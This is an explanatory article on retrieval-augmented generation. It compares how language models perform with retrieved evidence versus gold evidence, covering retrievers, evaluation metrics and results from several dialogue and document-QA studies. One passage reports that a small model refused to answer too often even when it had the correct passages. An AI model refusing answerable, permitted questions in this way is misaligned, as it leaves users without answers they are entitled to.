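# How language models use retrieved evidence compared with gold evidence

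## Retrieved evidence, gold evidence and the gap between them

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Its statements about the world come either from its weights, which are set during training, or from the text in its prompt. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds documents to the prompt. A search system, the retriever, finds documents related to a question, and the language model, the generator, uses them to write an answer. Developers use RAG when the answers are in private files, specialist literature or recent news. *Towards Trustworthy Retrieval Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Ni, Liu et al., 2025) lists medical question answering, legal drafting and financial summaries among the uses of RAG.

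When a RAG system answers wrongly, the retriever or the language model may be at fault. To find out which, researchers repeat the question with gold evidence in place of the retrieved documents. Gold evidence is the documents, pages or passages that a dataset marks as supporting the correct answer. If the model now answers correctly, retrieval was probably at fault. If the answer is still wrong, the model failed to use evidence that it had. The comparison is easy to run but harder to interpret, partly because the model may already know the answer and partly because the gold labels have faults.

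### One question through a RAG system

*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) gives the example question "Who is the bad guy in lord of the rings?" The system searches English Wikipedia, and the expected answer is Sauron.

Before anyone asks a question, Karpukhin and colleagues cut the articles into about 21 million separate blocks of 100 words and put the article's title at the front of each. This step can damage the evidence, because a cut may fall in the middle of the one sentence that matters, and many systems discard very short leftovers. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counts such losses separately, since no retriever can find text that is no longer in the collection.

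Next, an encoder (a second, smaller neural network) turns every passage into a vector, here a list of 768 numbers, and an index stores the vectors. When the question arrives, another encoder turns it into a vector of the same length. The similarity of question *q* and passage *p* is the dot product of the two vectors:

$$\mathrm{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

Training adjusts the encoders so that a question scores high with passages that answer it and low with others. The retriever ranks the passages by this score and returns the top *k*. Karpukhin and colleagues use *k* between 20 and 100, but many systems return only three or five passages.

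One useful passage for the example is about the actor Sala Baker, who played "the villain Sauron". It doesn't contain the phrase "bad guy", so BM25, a standard keyword method that scores passages by the words they share with the question, would have trouble finding it. Vectors, however, can place "bad guy" close to "villain". Keyword search is still common, and some systems search knowledge graphs or images of whole pages instead.

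The passages then go into the prompt. *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines* (2026) puts them in rank order with a dividing line between them, followed by the question. Muthyam limits the retrieved text to about 452 tokens, so a passage can rank among the top *k* and still not reach the model. Muthyam instructs the model to answer briefly from the context alone, and to reply that the answer was not found if the context doesn't contain it. The generator then writes its answer, which is "Sauron" if it is correct.

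The name RAG dates from 2020, when Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, joined the retriever of Karpukhin and colleagues to BART, a text-generating model with 400 million parameters. They trained the question encoder and the generator together, without telling the system which document it ought to find. In one version the generator worked from each retrieved document separately, and the system weighted the results by the retriever's confidence in each document:

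$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top } k} p_\eta(z \mid x)\; p_\theta(y \mid x, z)$$

Here *x* is the question, *z* is a document and *y* is the answer. The retriever supplies the first factor and the generator supplies the second. Later systems commonly put all the passages into one prompt and use a retriever and a generator that other people trained separately.

### Three conditions and two differences

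The experiments test the same model on the same questions under three conditions. In the no-context condition, the prompt contains only the question. In the retrieved condition, it contains the question and the retriever's documents, and in the gold condition, the question and the gold evidence.

*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer, 2020) compares answering without documents to a closed-book exam and answering with a searchable collection to an open-book exam. By the same analogy, the gold condition is an exam where the book is already open at the right page. *TANQ* (2024), a dataset of questions whose answers are tables, still uses the exam terms for its closed-book and open-book setups and calls a third setup "oracle", a common synonym for gold.

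Two subtractions follow. Writing *A* for accuracy,

$$\text{gold–retrieved gap} = A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{retrieved}}$$

$$\text{gain from gold evidence} = A_{\text{gold}} - A_{\text{no context}}$$

In an invented example, a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly with no documents, 65 with retrieved documents and 80 with gold evidence. The gap between retrieved and gold evidence is 15 points, and the gain from gold evidence over no documents is 40. The model still gets 20 questions wrong with the gold evidence in the prompt, and better search that only delivers the same evidence will not fix them.

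The gain from gold evidence also measures how useful a set of questions is for testing a retriever. If gold evidence barely raises the score, the questions are a poor test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the gain this way in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, where they call it "answerability accuracy".

Experiments define the gold condition differently. Liu and colleagues supply only the supporting documents. The oracle prompts in *TANQ* also contain gold documents for other questions, so the model has to pick out the right ones. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) compares a prompt containing every gold article plus 20 irrelevant ones with retrieval from a collection of 609 articles. *VELD-QA* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of questions about long PDF documents, adds a fourth condition in which the model works through the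 entire document. When the gold prompt contains only gold evidence, the gap between gold and retrieved results combines the losses from missing evidence and from distraction by surplus text, which some experiments measure separately. Extra documents in the gold prompt cause some of the same distraction there, so the gap can shrink even though the retriever is no better.

Researchers often treat the gold score as an upper bound for RAG, as Alghisi, Rizzoli and colleagues (2024) do in *Should We Fine-Tune or RAG?*, a study of dialogue systems. This is a reasonable working assumption, but it holds only if the labelled passage is the best evidence to give the model.

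### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose the system answers "Saruman", another villain of the story. The software may have lost the passage about Sauron when it split the articles, the retriever may have ranked the passage too low, or the prompt may have run out of room for it. The model may also have received the passage and still answered incorrectly. All four failures count the same in the accuracy score, as one wrong answer.

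Two systems can therefore both score 65 with retrieved evidence for opposite reasons, and that score alone isn't enough to tell them apart. Suppose one would reach 95 with gold evidence and the other only 68. The first system's owner should work on search. Better search would barely help the second system, which needs a better generator or perhaps a better way of presenting the documents.

Intermediate checks help show where errors arise. Muthyam records whether the retriever returned a passage from the right source, and then whether the answer was still present in the finished prompt. For systems with more stages, researchers can also supply gold information to individual stages. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) does this one stage at a time for questions that need several lookups in different databases.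 It supplies the correct databases, the correct plan of steps, the correct intermediate answers, or the correct evidence for every step. The rise in score in each case indicates how much errors at that stage had lowered it.

### Where gold evidence comes from

The most direct way to obtain gold evidence is to pay people to mark it. For *VELD-QA*, annotators wrote 15,000 questions about 5,859 PDF files. For nearly all the questions, they recorded the supporting pages and the charts, tables or text on those pages that the answer relies on. In the multi-page files, the gold pages make up a median of 1.7% of the document, which gives some idea of how hard they are to retrieve. Sourati and colleagues note that their labels do not prove that every cited element is necessary. Natural Questions, a widely used dataset, instead uses real Google queries, for which annotators identified answers in Wikipedia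 articles.

A second method starts from the document. For SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, people read a Wikipedia paragraph and wrote questions about it, so each question comes with its gold paragraph. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that these questions tend to repeat the paragraph's wording, which gives keyword search an advantage, and that many make little sense to someone who has not seen the paragraph.

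Other datasets contain only questions and answers, so researchers search the collection for a passage containing the answer string and label it gold. For TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, Karpukhin and colleagues used the highest-ranked BM25 passage that contained the answer, and dropped the question if none of the top 100 passages did. They used these passages to train their retriever, but the same shortcut can also be used for evaluation.

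String matching is a weak criterion because it can accept passages that don't answer the question and reject passages that do. A list of Tolkien's characters contains the word "Sauron" without saying who the villain is, while a passage about "the Dark Lord who forged the One Ring" may answer the question without naming him. Chang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Chunk Selection for Mobile Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, describe both kinds of error and replace string matching with a language model that reads the question and passage and replies yes or no on whether the evidence is sufficient. String matching is least reliable for short answers. Muthyam gives the examples "South" and "5,000", which appear throughout a large collection, and therefore counts a retrieved passage as correct only if it comes from the paragraph on which the question was based.

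Even careful labels are usually incomplete. Wikipedia identifies Sauron as the villain in many places, but a dataset may mark just one of them. A retriever that returns another is then counted as wrong, even though it found usable evidence.

### What the model already knows

Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights without any document. Roberts and colleagues tested it directly in 2020 by training models to answer trivia and search-engine questions with no supporting text, so the answers had to come from the parameters. Lewis and colleagues contrasted this "parametric memory" with the "non-parametric memory" of the document index, which people can inspect and replace without retraining.

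Parametric knowledge makes the conditions harder to compare. A question that the model answers correctly under all three conditions adds nothing to the gap or to the gain. If a model has memorized 60 of 100 answers and gives them whatever the prompt contains, it will score at least 60 even when the retriever returns useless passages. Differences between retrievers can then affect only the other 40 questions. Liu and colleagues argue that the problem grows over time because published test questions end up in the training data of later models. This raises both the no-context score and the retrieved score, even though the retriever is no better.

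A correct answer also doesn't show that the model used the passage. If a model was trained on much of the web, its training data very likely mentions Sauron many times. When it answers "Sauron" with the Sala Baker passage in the prompt, it may have used the passage or ignored it, and the answer is the same either way. Lewis and colleagues' original system sometimes answered correctly when none of the documents it retrieved contained the answer.

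A no-context run is the obvious way to check whether a model used the retrieved passage. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) prompts the model to use only its own knowledge and to assume no external documents. A correct answer under this prompt shows that the model could answer without the passage, but not which source it relied on when it had both. A wrong answer that becomes correct once the passage is added is better evidence of use, but it isn't conclusive. Models often sample their answers with some randomness, and the passage may only cue a fact that the model had stored but failed to produce.

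### Two meanings of attribution

Attributing an answer means tracing it to a source. Corroborative attribution means finding the source that supports the answer, while contributive attribution means finding the source that caused the model to give it.

Suppose the model reads the passage about Sala Baker, confuses the actor with the role, and answers that the bad guy is Sala Baker. No passage supports this answer, so a corroborative method has nothing to return. A contributive method should return the Sala Baker passage, because the model would not have made the mistake without it. If the model instead answers "Sauron" entirely from memory, the same passage corroborates the answer even though it contributed nothing to it.

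The terms corroboration and contribution come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). Worledge and colleagues observe that corroboration does not depend on the model, because the same sources would support the same answer from a different model. Contribution does depend on the model, and they reserve the term for training data, where the test is whether a model trained without a given document would have behaved differently. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) applied the idea to the prompt, giving each part of the supplied text a score for its importance to the generated answer, and named this task context attribution. Testing contribution this way takes far less computation, since deleting a passage from a prompt requires one more run of the model, while deleting a document from the training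 data requires training again.

### The measures

Recall at *k* is the share of the gold passages or pages that appear among the retriever's top *k*. A question is covered only if *all* its gold evidence appears there. If a question needs two passages and the retriever finds only one, recall is 50% and the question is not covered. A third measure, Hit@k, counts this case as a success because it requires only one correct passage.

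Exact match gives credit only if the model's answer is identical to a reference answer, usually after both are lowercased and stripped of punctuation, articles and extra spaces. It is easy to compute and strict, sometimes unreasonably so. Roberts and colleagues found that it rejected "April 15th" where the reference was "April 15".

Grading by a second language model avoids this. The grader receives the question, the reference and the answer, and judges whether the answer agrees with the reference in meaning. Under the grading instructions in *On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG Pipelines*, for instance, "Barack Obama" is correct where the reference has only "Obama". Sourati and colleagues also give half credit for partly correct answers, and they don't tell the grader which model wrote the answer or under which condition.

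Perplexity works differently, because it ignores what the model would have written. The researcher feeds in a reference answer of *n* tokens and reads off the probability that the model assigned to each one, given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid \text{prompt}, y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Alghisi and colleagues use perplexity to evaluate dialogue, where a good reply can take many forms and the usual automatic scores agree poorly with human judgments. But a model that can produce a good reply may still have a high perplexity if the reference reply is worded differently.

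## Dialogue experiments with no, retrieved and gold knowledge

In a conversation, a reply has to fit what the other person has said as well as the facts in the document. A model can therefore repeat the right document accurately and still reply badly. Alghisi and colleagues, at the University of Trento, tested the no-context, retrieved and gold conditions on several kinds of dialogue. Their two models date from 2023 and have only 7 billion parameters each, so the scores are a poor guide to current systems. The study is still useful because it evaluated the same conditions both automatically and with human raters, and the results often conflicted.

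### The Trento design

Alghisi and colleagues adapted both Llama-2 Chat and Mistral Instruct in two ways, prompting and fine-tuning. For prompting, they gave the model a written instruction and left its weights unchanged. They tried three instructions for each kind of dialogue, one of them blank, and kept the one that worked best on development data. For fine-tuning, they trained the model further on example dialogues using LoRA, which saves compute by adjusting only a small number of added weights.

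The experiments covered four kinds of dialogue. The open-domain dialogues were everyday small talk with no accompanying documents, so they were tested only without added knowledge. The knowledge-grounded dialogues came from Wizard of Wikipedia, a dataset in which one speaker can consult about 61 Wikipedia passages at each turn. In the task-oriented dialogues, a user wants something done, such as booking a hotel, and the assistant can consult 2,900 answers to frequently asked questions. The question-answering set, NarrativeQA, contains questions about books and films, with plot summaries as the evidence.

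In the retrieved condition, an off-the-shelf encoder picked the three documents closest to the conversation so far. In the gold condition, the model received the ground-truth document.

The retriever was least accurate in task-oriented dialogue, where it had the most documents to search. It was more accurate on NarrativeQA, which had 355 documents, than on Wizard of Wikipedia, which had about 61. But the Wizard of Wikipedia result understates how well the retriever did, because although it seldom found the exact sentence the human speaker had used, it found a sentence from the same paragraph more than 69% of the time.

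### What happened to perplexity

The table shows question answering results. Lower perplexity is better, and the last three columns give the percentage of answers that human raters judged valid.

| Model | Perplexity, no context | Perplexity, retrieved | Perplexity, gold | Valid, no context | Valid, retrieved | Valid, gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, prompted | 1442 | 625 | 298 | 10% | 35% | 80% |
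| Llama-2, fine-tuned | 12.0 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 15% | 45% | 75% |
| Mistral, prompted | 91 | 43 | 17 | 20% | 25% | 80% |
| Mistral, fine-tuned | 14.1 | 6.0 | 4.9 | 20% | 40% | 70% |

With the gold summary, prompted Llama-2's perplexity fell from 1442 to 298, which means the model assigned each token of the reference answer nearly five times as much probability on (geometric) average. Retrieved summaries produced a smaller improvement.

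Retrieval hardly helped on Wizard of Wikipedia. Prompted Llama-2 had a perplexity of 35.2 with no documents, 33.1 with retrieved documents and 24.4 with gold knowledge. This is consistent with the retriever usually finding the right paragraph but missing the right sentence.

In task-oriented dialogue, even gold documents barely helped. Prompted Llama-2 scored 25.2 without documents, 24.7 with retrieved ones and 23.8 with gold ones (lower is better). The fine-tuned models did slightly better without documents than with gold ones, with Llama-2 scoring 3.06 and 3.12 respectively, and Mistral 3.56 and 3.58.

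Parametric knowledge probably explains much of this. Alghisi and colleagues found that 82% of the knowledge used in testing overlapped with the training data, so a fine-tuned model could have learned many of the answers already. They then looked only at turns whose documents were new at test time. They scored the replies with BLEU-4, which measures the word sequences a reply shares with the reference. On these turns, gold documents raised BLEU-4 from 4.3 to 8.5 for fine-tuned Llama-2 and from 5.8 to 10.6 for fine-tuned Mistral, while retrieved documents lowered it to 3.2 and 4.8 respectively. Across the whole test set, both retrieved and gold documents had lowered BLEU-4, so the overlap had hidden the benefit of gold documents.

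### What the raters thought

Alghisi and colleagues gave five dialogues to each of 75 crowd workers and kept the work of the 65 who passed quality control. The raters judged whether each reply referred to the conversation so far ("contextualized") and whether it was an appropriate continuation. For question answering, "contextualized" meant that the answer drew on the gold document, and raters separately judged whether the answer contained the right information ("validity"). Agreement between raters was 0.65 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

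In question answering, prompted Llama-2's share of valid answers was 45 percentage points higher with gold knowledge than with retrieved knowledge. The gap was between 30 and 55 points in the other three rows of the table. Finding the right summary was the main difficulty, but 20% to 30% of answers still failed with the gold summary in the prompt. Some of these failures reflect the raters or the dataset, because the human-written reference answers scored only 90%.

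In task-oriented dialogue, by contrast, prompted Llama-2 did worse with documents. Its replies were contextualized 70% of the time when it had no documents, 65% when it had retrieved documents and 40% when it had gold ones. The share of appropriate replies fell from 60% without documents to 45% with either retrieved or gold documents.

Every percentage in the ratings is a multiple of 5, which suggests that each is based on only 20 replies. With samples that small, two percentages near the middle of the scale have to differ by about 30 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The rise in valid answers from 35% to 80% would be a rise from 7 replies to 16, and Fisher's exact test, which is designed for small counts, gives a probability of about 0.01 that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large. The fall in contextualized replies from 65% to 40% would be a fall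 from 13 to 8, which is weak evidence of a real difference because the probability is about 0.2.

Contextualization was lower with gold than with retrieved documents in all four task-oriented settings, although two of the other three drops were 10 points and one was 5. Across the four settings, 61 of 80 replies were contextualized with retrieved documents and 51 with gold, a difference that chance could still explain. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the differences in question answering, where the total number of valid answers out of 80 was 13 with no documents, 29 with retrieved documents and 61 with gold. With gold summaries, prompted Llama-2 beat the fine-tuned version by 80% to 75%, but this is a difference of one reply, which is too small to be meaningful.

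If the task-oriented drop is real, it is probably because the model uses the document at the expense of the conversation. For example, when a user who has mentioned arriving late at a particular hotel asks about parking, a model given the right entry may recite the parking rules but ignore the late arrival. Fine-tuning seems to help, since it trains the model on many replies that combine the document with the conversation. With gold documents, 85% of fine-tuned Llama-2's replies were contextualized, against 40% when the same model was only prompted, a difference that is hard to attribute to an unlucky sample of 20 replies. In the study's gradient-based analysis, the document also contributed more to the output after fine-tuning.

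### Why perplexity and people disagree

In question answering without context, fine-tuning cut Llama-2's perplexity from 1442 to 12 but raised the share of valid answers only from 10% to 15%.

The difference is mostly due to answer length. The reference answers in NarrativeQA average 4.26 tokens, while a prompted chat model tends to write full sentences. If the reference is "his brother" but the model would have begun with "The main character discovers that...", it gives "his" a very low probability as the first word, even if its full answer would have been correct. Fine-tuning trains the model to answer briefly, which sharply lowers perplexity even though the model may have no more information about the book than before. Measures of word overlap have a similar problem. With gold summaries, prompted Llama-2 scored 23 on ROUGE-L, which measures the longest word sequence shared with the reference,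 and fine-tuned Llama-2 scored 73, but raters found their answers about equally valid.

Two Llama-2 systems ranked in opposite orders on perplexity and human ratings of validity. Fine-tuned Llama-2 with no documents had a perplexity of 12, which is better than the 298 for prompted Llama-2 with gold documents. But raters found only 15% of the fine-tuned system's answers valid, compared with 80% for the prompted system.

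Perplexity and human ratings also conflict in open-domain dialogue, where the model receives no documents. Fine-tuning made Llama-2 better at predicting the dataset's replies, lowering its perplexity from 64 to 5.7, but the share of its replies that were contextualized fell from 85% to 45%, and raters marked many more replies as hallucinated or incoherent.

Perplexity is more useful for comparing conditions within one model and one adaptation method, because the typical length and phrasing of the responses then stay roughly the same. In every row of the table, gold knowledge gives the best result on both measures, followed by retrieved knowledge and then no context.

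### Hallucination and attribution in earlier studies

Before the Trento study, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tested BART on Wizard of Wikipedia in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. They gave the model no knowledge, five passages retrieved from the whole of Wikipedia, or the gold passage. They measured perplexity and a metric of their own, Knowledge F1. F1 measures word overlap between two texts, balancing the share of each text's words that appear in the other. Ordinary F1 compares the model's reply with the human reply, while Knowledge F1 compares it with the passage the human was reading.

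BART's perplexity fell from 14.8 without knowledge to 11.6 with retrieved knowledge and 7.9 with gold knowledge, while its Knowledge F1 rose from 17.7 to 26.0 and 61.2. The score of 61.2 shows that BART was drawing on the gold passage, but it is too high for natural conversation. The human replies scored only 35.9, so BART was copying far more than people did. Fine-tuned Llama-2 behaved similarly on this dataset in the Trento study, scoring 76 against 38 for the human replies.

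The pattern did not hold on the second dataset, CMU_DoG, which consists of conversations about films. Perplexity was 15.4 with no knowledge, 12.8 with retrieved passages and 14.2 with gold, so retrieval did better than gold knowledge, which was supposed to be the upper limit. The human replies had a Knowledge F1 of only 5.2, which suggests that people were mostly chatting about the film and paying little attention to the passage. If so, the gold passage couldn't do much to help a model predict the reply.

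Shuster and colleagues also had people judge 100 replies from each of nine systems. Raters found factual errors in 68% of replies from BART alone, 17% from a standard RAG version with five passages, and 8% from a version that encodes each passage separately and combines them as it writes. A drop that large is convincing even though the raters were researchers in the same laboratory. Giving the last system 25 passages instead of five raised its hallucination rate to 20%. The standard version's rate also rose with more passages, though less clearly (17% to 22%), while its perplexity on the validation data improved slightly, so perplexity again failed to reflect a problem that readers noticed. None of the nine systems had gold passages, so the ratings can't show how much hallucination better retrieval would have removed.

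In *Characterizing Attribution and Fluency Tradeoffs for Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Aksitov, Chang and colleagues (2023) studied the tradeoff between following the supplied evidence and fitting the conversation. They tested Google's PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, on 100 dialogues from QReCC, a dataset of conversational questions about web pages. They scored each reply on whether the supplied evidence supported it (attribution in the corroborative sense) and whether it made sense in the conversation (their stand-in for fluency).

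Aksitov and colleagues collected human ratings for 400 replies. Rating the whole experiment this way was too expensive, so they scored it automatically and used the human ratings to check the scores. For attribution, a model judged whether any two consecutive sentences of the evidence implied the reply, and it agreed with the human raters 87% of the time. PaLM itself scored whether the reply made sense, with an error rate of about 4%.

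Replies scored well on both attribution and fluency when the model had the golden passage and the full conversation. Removing either one lowered the scores more than using a smaller model did. The researchers then limited the space in the prompt and replaced the oldest turns of the conversation, one at a time, with more of the evidence. Attribution rose, but the replies made less sense. From this they argue that retrieving several passages instead of one can improve attribution at the expense of fluency.

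The argument is reasonable for short prompts, but the experiment involved very little retrieval. The "retrieved" prompts always contained the golden passage, so they tested only the effect of distracting passages, and the scores for weaker retrievers were interpolated between results with golden and wrong evidence. The dialogues were also unusually easy to attribute, because the researchers kept only those whose golden answer appeared word for word in the evidence. The trade-off doesn't fully explain the Trento result. Alghisi and colleagues did not remove turns to make room for the documents, so if gold documents made replies less contextualized, the model was making less use of a conversation that was still in its prompt.

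### Newer models

The pattern mostly holds in more recent work on conversational question answering, but the size of the gap varies widely.

For *MTRAG*, Katsis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2025) at IBM had trained annotators create 110 conversations with a live RAG system, correcting its passages and answers as they went. They then tested nine models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, with only the gold passages, with the gold passages plus enough retrieved ones to make five, and with five retrieved passages. The second condition separates the effect of distracting passages from the effect of missing evidence.

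Language models judged the responses on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o scored 0.73 with gold passages, 0.68 when extra passages were added to the gold ones, and 0.66 with retrieved passages alone, so most of its loss came from the extra text. Llama 3.1 405B scored 0.70, 0.68 and 0.63, so most of its loss came from missing evidence. Across the nine models, the gap between gold and retrieved passages ranged from zero to 0.08. The smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, had no gap, but this doesn't show that its retrieval was good. It refused to answer too often when it had only gold passages, and extra passages made its decisions about when to answer slightly more accurate.

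These gaps are surprisingly small for a retriever that found only about half of the marked passages (89% on the first turn of a conversation and 47% on later turns). Some unmarked passages may have been good enough, and some of the questions had no answer in the collection. The human-corrected answers scored 0.94. Even with gold passages, GPT-4o scored 0.21 lower than that, which is three times the 0.07 it lost by using retrieved passages. Human raters compared some of the models' replies with the human answers, but they did not compare replies based on gold passages with replies based on retrieved ones. The judges' scores also correlated only weakly with the raters' preferences, at 0.33, so readers might not notice a difference of 0.07.

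Alushi, Strich and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive Comparison of RAG Methods Across Multi-Domain Conversational QA*, found much larger gaps. They ran all three conditions on eight datasets and scored answers by F1. The table gives their results for Llama 3 8B with a basic retriever.

| Dataset | Recall at 5 | F1, no context | F1, retrieved | F1, gold | Gold–retrieved gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
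| DoQA | 97.2 | 21.6 | 36.2 | 38.2 | 2.0 |
| Doc2Dial | 70.1 | 21.1 | 26.3 | 37.0 | 10.7 |
| QuAC | 52.6 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 38.0 | 12.6 |
| QReCC | 56.0 | 35.9 | 36.5 | 54.1 | 17.6 |
| INSCIT | 15.7 | 20.5 | 19.2 | 37.2 | 18.0 |
| TopiOCQA | 14.2 | 34.2 | 33.9 | 59.0 | 25.1 |
| CoQA | 81.7 | 28.9 | 58.3 | 83.9 | 25.6 |
| SQA | 79.2 | 25.1 | 43.8 | 69.6 | 25.8 |

Models scored higher with gold knowledge than with retrieved knowledge on every dataset. This also held for the larger Gemma 3 27B, with gaps from 2 to 37 points. The gap was very small where the retriever nearly always succeeded, as on DoQA. Retrieved passages did not help on TopiOCQA and INSCIT, where the retriever nearly always failed.

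On CoQA, the retriever found the gold passage for 82% of the questions, yet F1 was 26 points lower with retrieved passages than with gold ones. If missing evidence were the only problem, F1 with retrieval would be about 74, but it was 58. The estimate of 74 uses the model's gold score for questions where the passage was found and its no-context score for the rest. The other passages in the prompt probably account for the remaining 16 points, although this rough calculation assumes that the model received all five results and that the questions on which the retriever failed were of average difficulty.

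F1 also favours answers as short as the reference, a weakness that showed in the Trento ratings. On DoQA, whose references are informal forum posts, Llama scored only 38 even with gold evidence. Alushi and colleagues collected no human ratings, so their results can't show how many of those answers a person would have accepted.

Neither of these newer studies tests the more surprising Trento finding, that gold documents may make task-oriented replies less attentive to the user. The closest evidence comes from Doc2Dial, a set of conversations about social welfare in which the assistant often has to ask about the user's circumstances. Gold passages did raise F1 there, but a reply can share many words with the reference and still ignore what the user said earlier.

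Recent evidence suggests that models lose track of conversations even when retrieval works. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) took 750 questions that each need several facts and had a simulated user reveal them one clue at a time. Across ten models and seven retrievers, F1 fell by 5.1 points, or about 12%, compared with asking the full question at once, even when the search used everything the user had said so far. With no documents, it fell by 4.0 points. In some cases the retriever found the evidence over the course of the conversation, but the model failed to put it together. Handa and Azad ran no gold condition, so their results don't show how much of the loss perfect retrieval would prevent. They scored each conversation by the model's best answer at any point, so a user who accepted the first answer would often have done worse.

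## The size of the gap on question-answering benchmarks

The gap between gold and retrieved evidence ranged from 0 to 37 points in the conversational experiments, and it also varies widely on self-contained questions. The strongest models of late 2026 lose about 6 to 8 points when they answer from retrieved pages of a long document instead of the gold pages. In a small test with questions that draw on several news articles, the gap was 26 to 34 points. On one difficult benchmark, an agent that can search many times has reduced the gap to at most about 5 points.

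### Nine models on long PDF files

Sourati and colleagues tested nine models on 1,452 VELD-QA questions. In the retrieved condition, each model received images of the document's three highest-ranked pages. The visual retrievers compared the question with page images rather than extracted text. Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the answers. When GPT-5.5 regraded 3,323 of them, it gave the same grade 89% of the time.

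| Model | Question only | Retrieved pages | Gold pages | All pages | Gold–retrieved gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.1 | 37.1 | 39.1 | 28.2 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 16.5 | 60.8 | 64.6 | 56.6 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.0 | 71.3 | 76.0 | 72.0 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 18.1 | 74.9 | 81.2 | 78.9 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.4 | 74.9 | 81.7 | 79.1 | 6.9 |
| MUSE Glimmer 30B | 13.2 | 66.4 | 73.9 | 53.2 | 7.5 |
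| GPT-6 Astra | 19.9 | 72.5 | 80.2 | 75.4 | 7.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.2 | 59.4 | 74.0 | 56.0 | 14.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.6 | 51.7 | 70.5 | 46.1 | 18.7 |

(Some gaps differ by 0.1 or 0.2 from a plain subtraction, presumably because of rounding and because the gap uses only questions scored in both conditions.)

Claude Opus 5.5 scores 81.7 with gold pages, 74.9 with retrieved pages, and 21.4 without the document. Gold pages therefore add about 60 points, and retrieved pages add 89% as much. Using retrieved pages instead of gold ones lowers the score by about 7 points, far less than the 18.3 points Opus still misses with the gold pages in the prompt.

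Gemma 3 12B, the weakest model, has the smallest gap. It loses 2.1 points, but it scores only 39.1 with gold pages, which leaves it less room to fall than stronger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 18.7 points with the same retriever, so the gap depends on the model as well as the retriever. Gemma's small gap may also be partly noise. In separate runs with GPT-5.4, scores on chart questions differed by 1.6 points between the gold and retrieved conditions, even though both supplied the same page.

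Those chart questions lower the overall gaps, because every chart document is a single page and the retriever can't miss it. Charts make up 413 of the 1,452 test questions. If they contribute nothing to the gap, the gap on the other questions is about 1.4 times the figure in the table, or 9.6 points for Opus.

The comparison between models is also slightly uneven because they didn't all use the same retriever. GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models used ColPali, which put 83% of the gold pages in its top three on the non-chart questions. The other six models used ColQwen2, which put 88% in its top three. The first three models, which were the strongest, would probably have had somewhat smaller gaps with ColQwen2.

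Models can avoid retrieval errors by reading the whole document. Sourati and colleagues had each model do this, in batches if the document was longer than eight pages, and then combine its findings. Only GPT-6 Astra and the two Claude models scored higher than they did with retrieval, by 2.8 to 4.3 points. GPT-5.5 scored about the same, and five other models did worse, by up to 13 points. The three models that improved gained 5 to 8 points on documents of up to 100 pages but at most 3.5 points on longer ones. They still scored 2.3 to 4.8 points below their scores with gold evidence.

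The gap also depends on the type of document. On pages with complex layouts from financial and business reports, the nine models scored on average around ten points lower with retrieved pages than with gold pages. On similar pages from academic documents, the average barely changed (64.0 with gold pages and 63.7 with retrieved ones), because the models had trouble reading those layouts even when they had the right page.

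### Splitting the gap by coverage

A gap of 7 points could mean that the model loses a little on every question or a great deal on a few. Coverage helps to tell these apart. Let $g_i$ be the model's score on question $i$ with gold evidence and $r_i$ its score with retrieved evidence. Over $N$ questions, the gap is the average difference:

$$G = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(g_i - r_i)$$

Now sort the questions into $N_c$ that the retriever covered completely and $N_m$ for which it missed at least some gold evidence. Adding up each group separately gives

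$$G = \frac{N_c}{N}\,G_c + \frac{N_m}{N}\,G_m$$

where $G_c$ is the average gap on covered questions and $G_m$ is the average gap on the others. This is only arithmetic, so it holds for any model and any retriever. The interpretation needs more care. $G_c$ can't come from missing evidence, at least if the labels are right, so it is the natural place to look for distraction. $G_m$ combines the cost of the missing page with any distraction from the pages that the retriever returned instead.

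VELD-QA has 1,039 test questions that are not about charts. Sourati and colleagues report that the top three pages included all the gold pages for 886 of them (85.3%) and missed at least one for 153 (14.7%). The Claude models and GPT-6 Astra lost 1.9 to 4.2 points on covered questions and 35 to 39 points on missed ones. For a model near the middle of both ranges, the gap would be

$$0.853 \times 3 + 0.147 \times 37 = 2.6 + 5.4 = 8.0$$

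About a seventh of the questions would thus account for two-thirds of the gap. Sourati and colleagues found a similar share for GPT-5.4, where missed pages accounted for 5.1 points of an 8.0-point gap.

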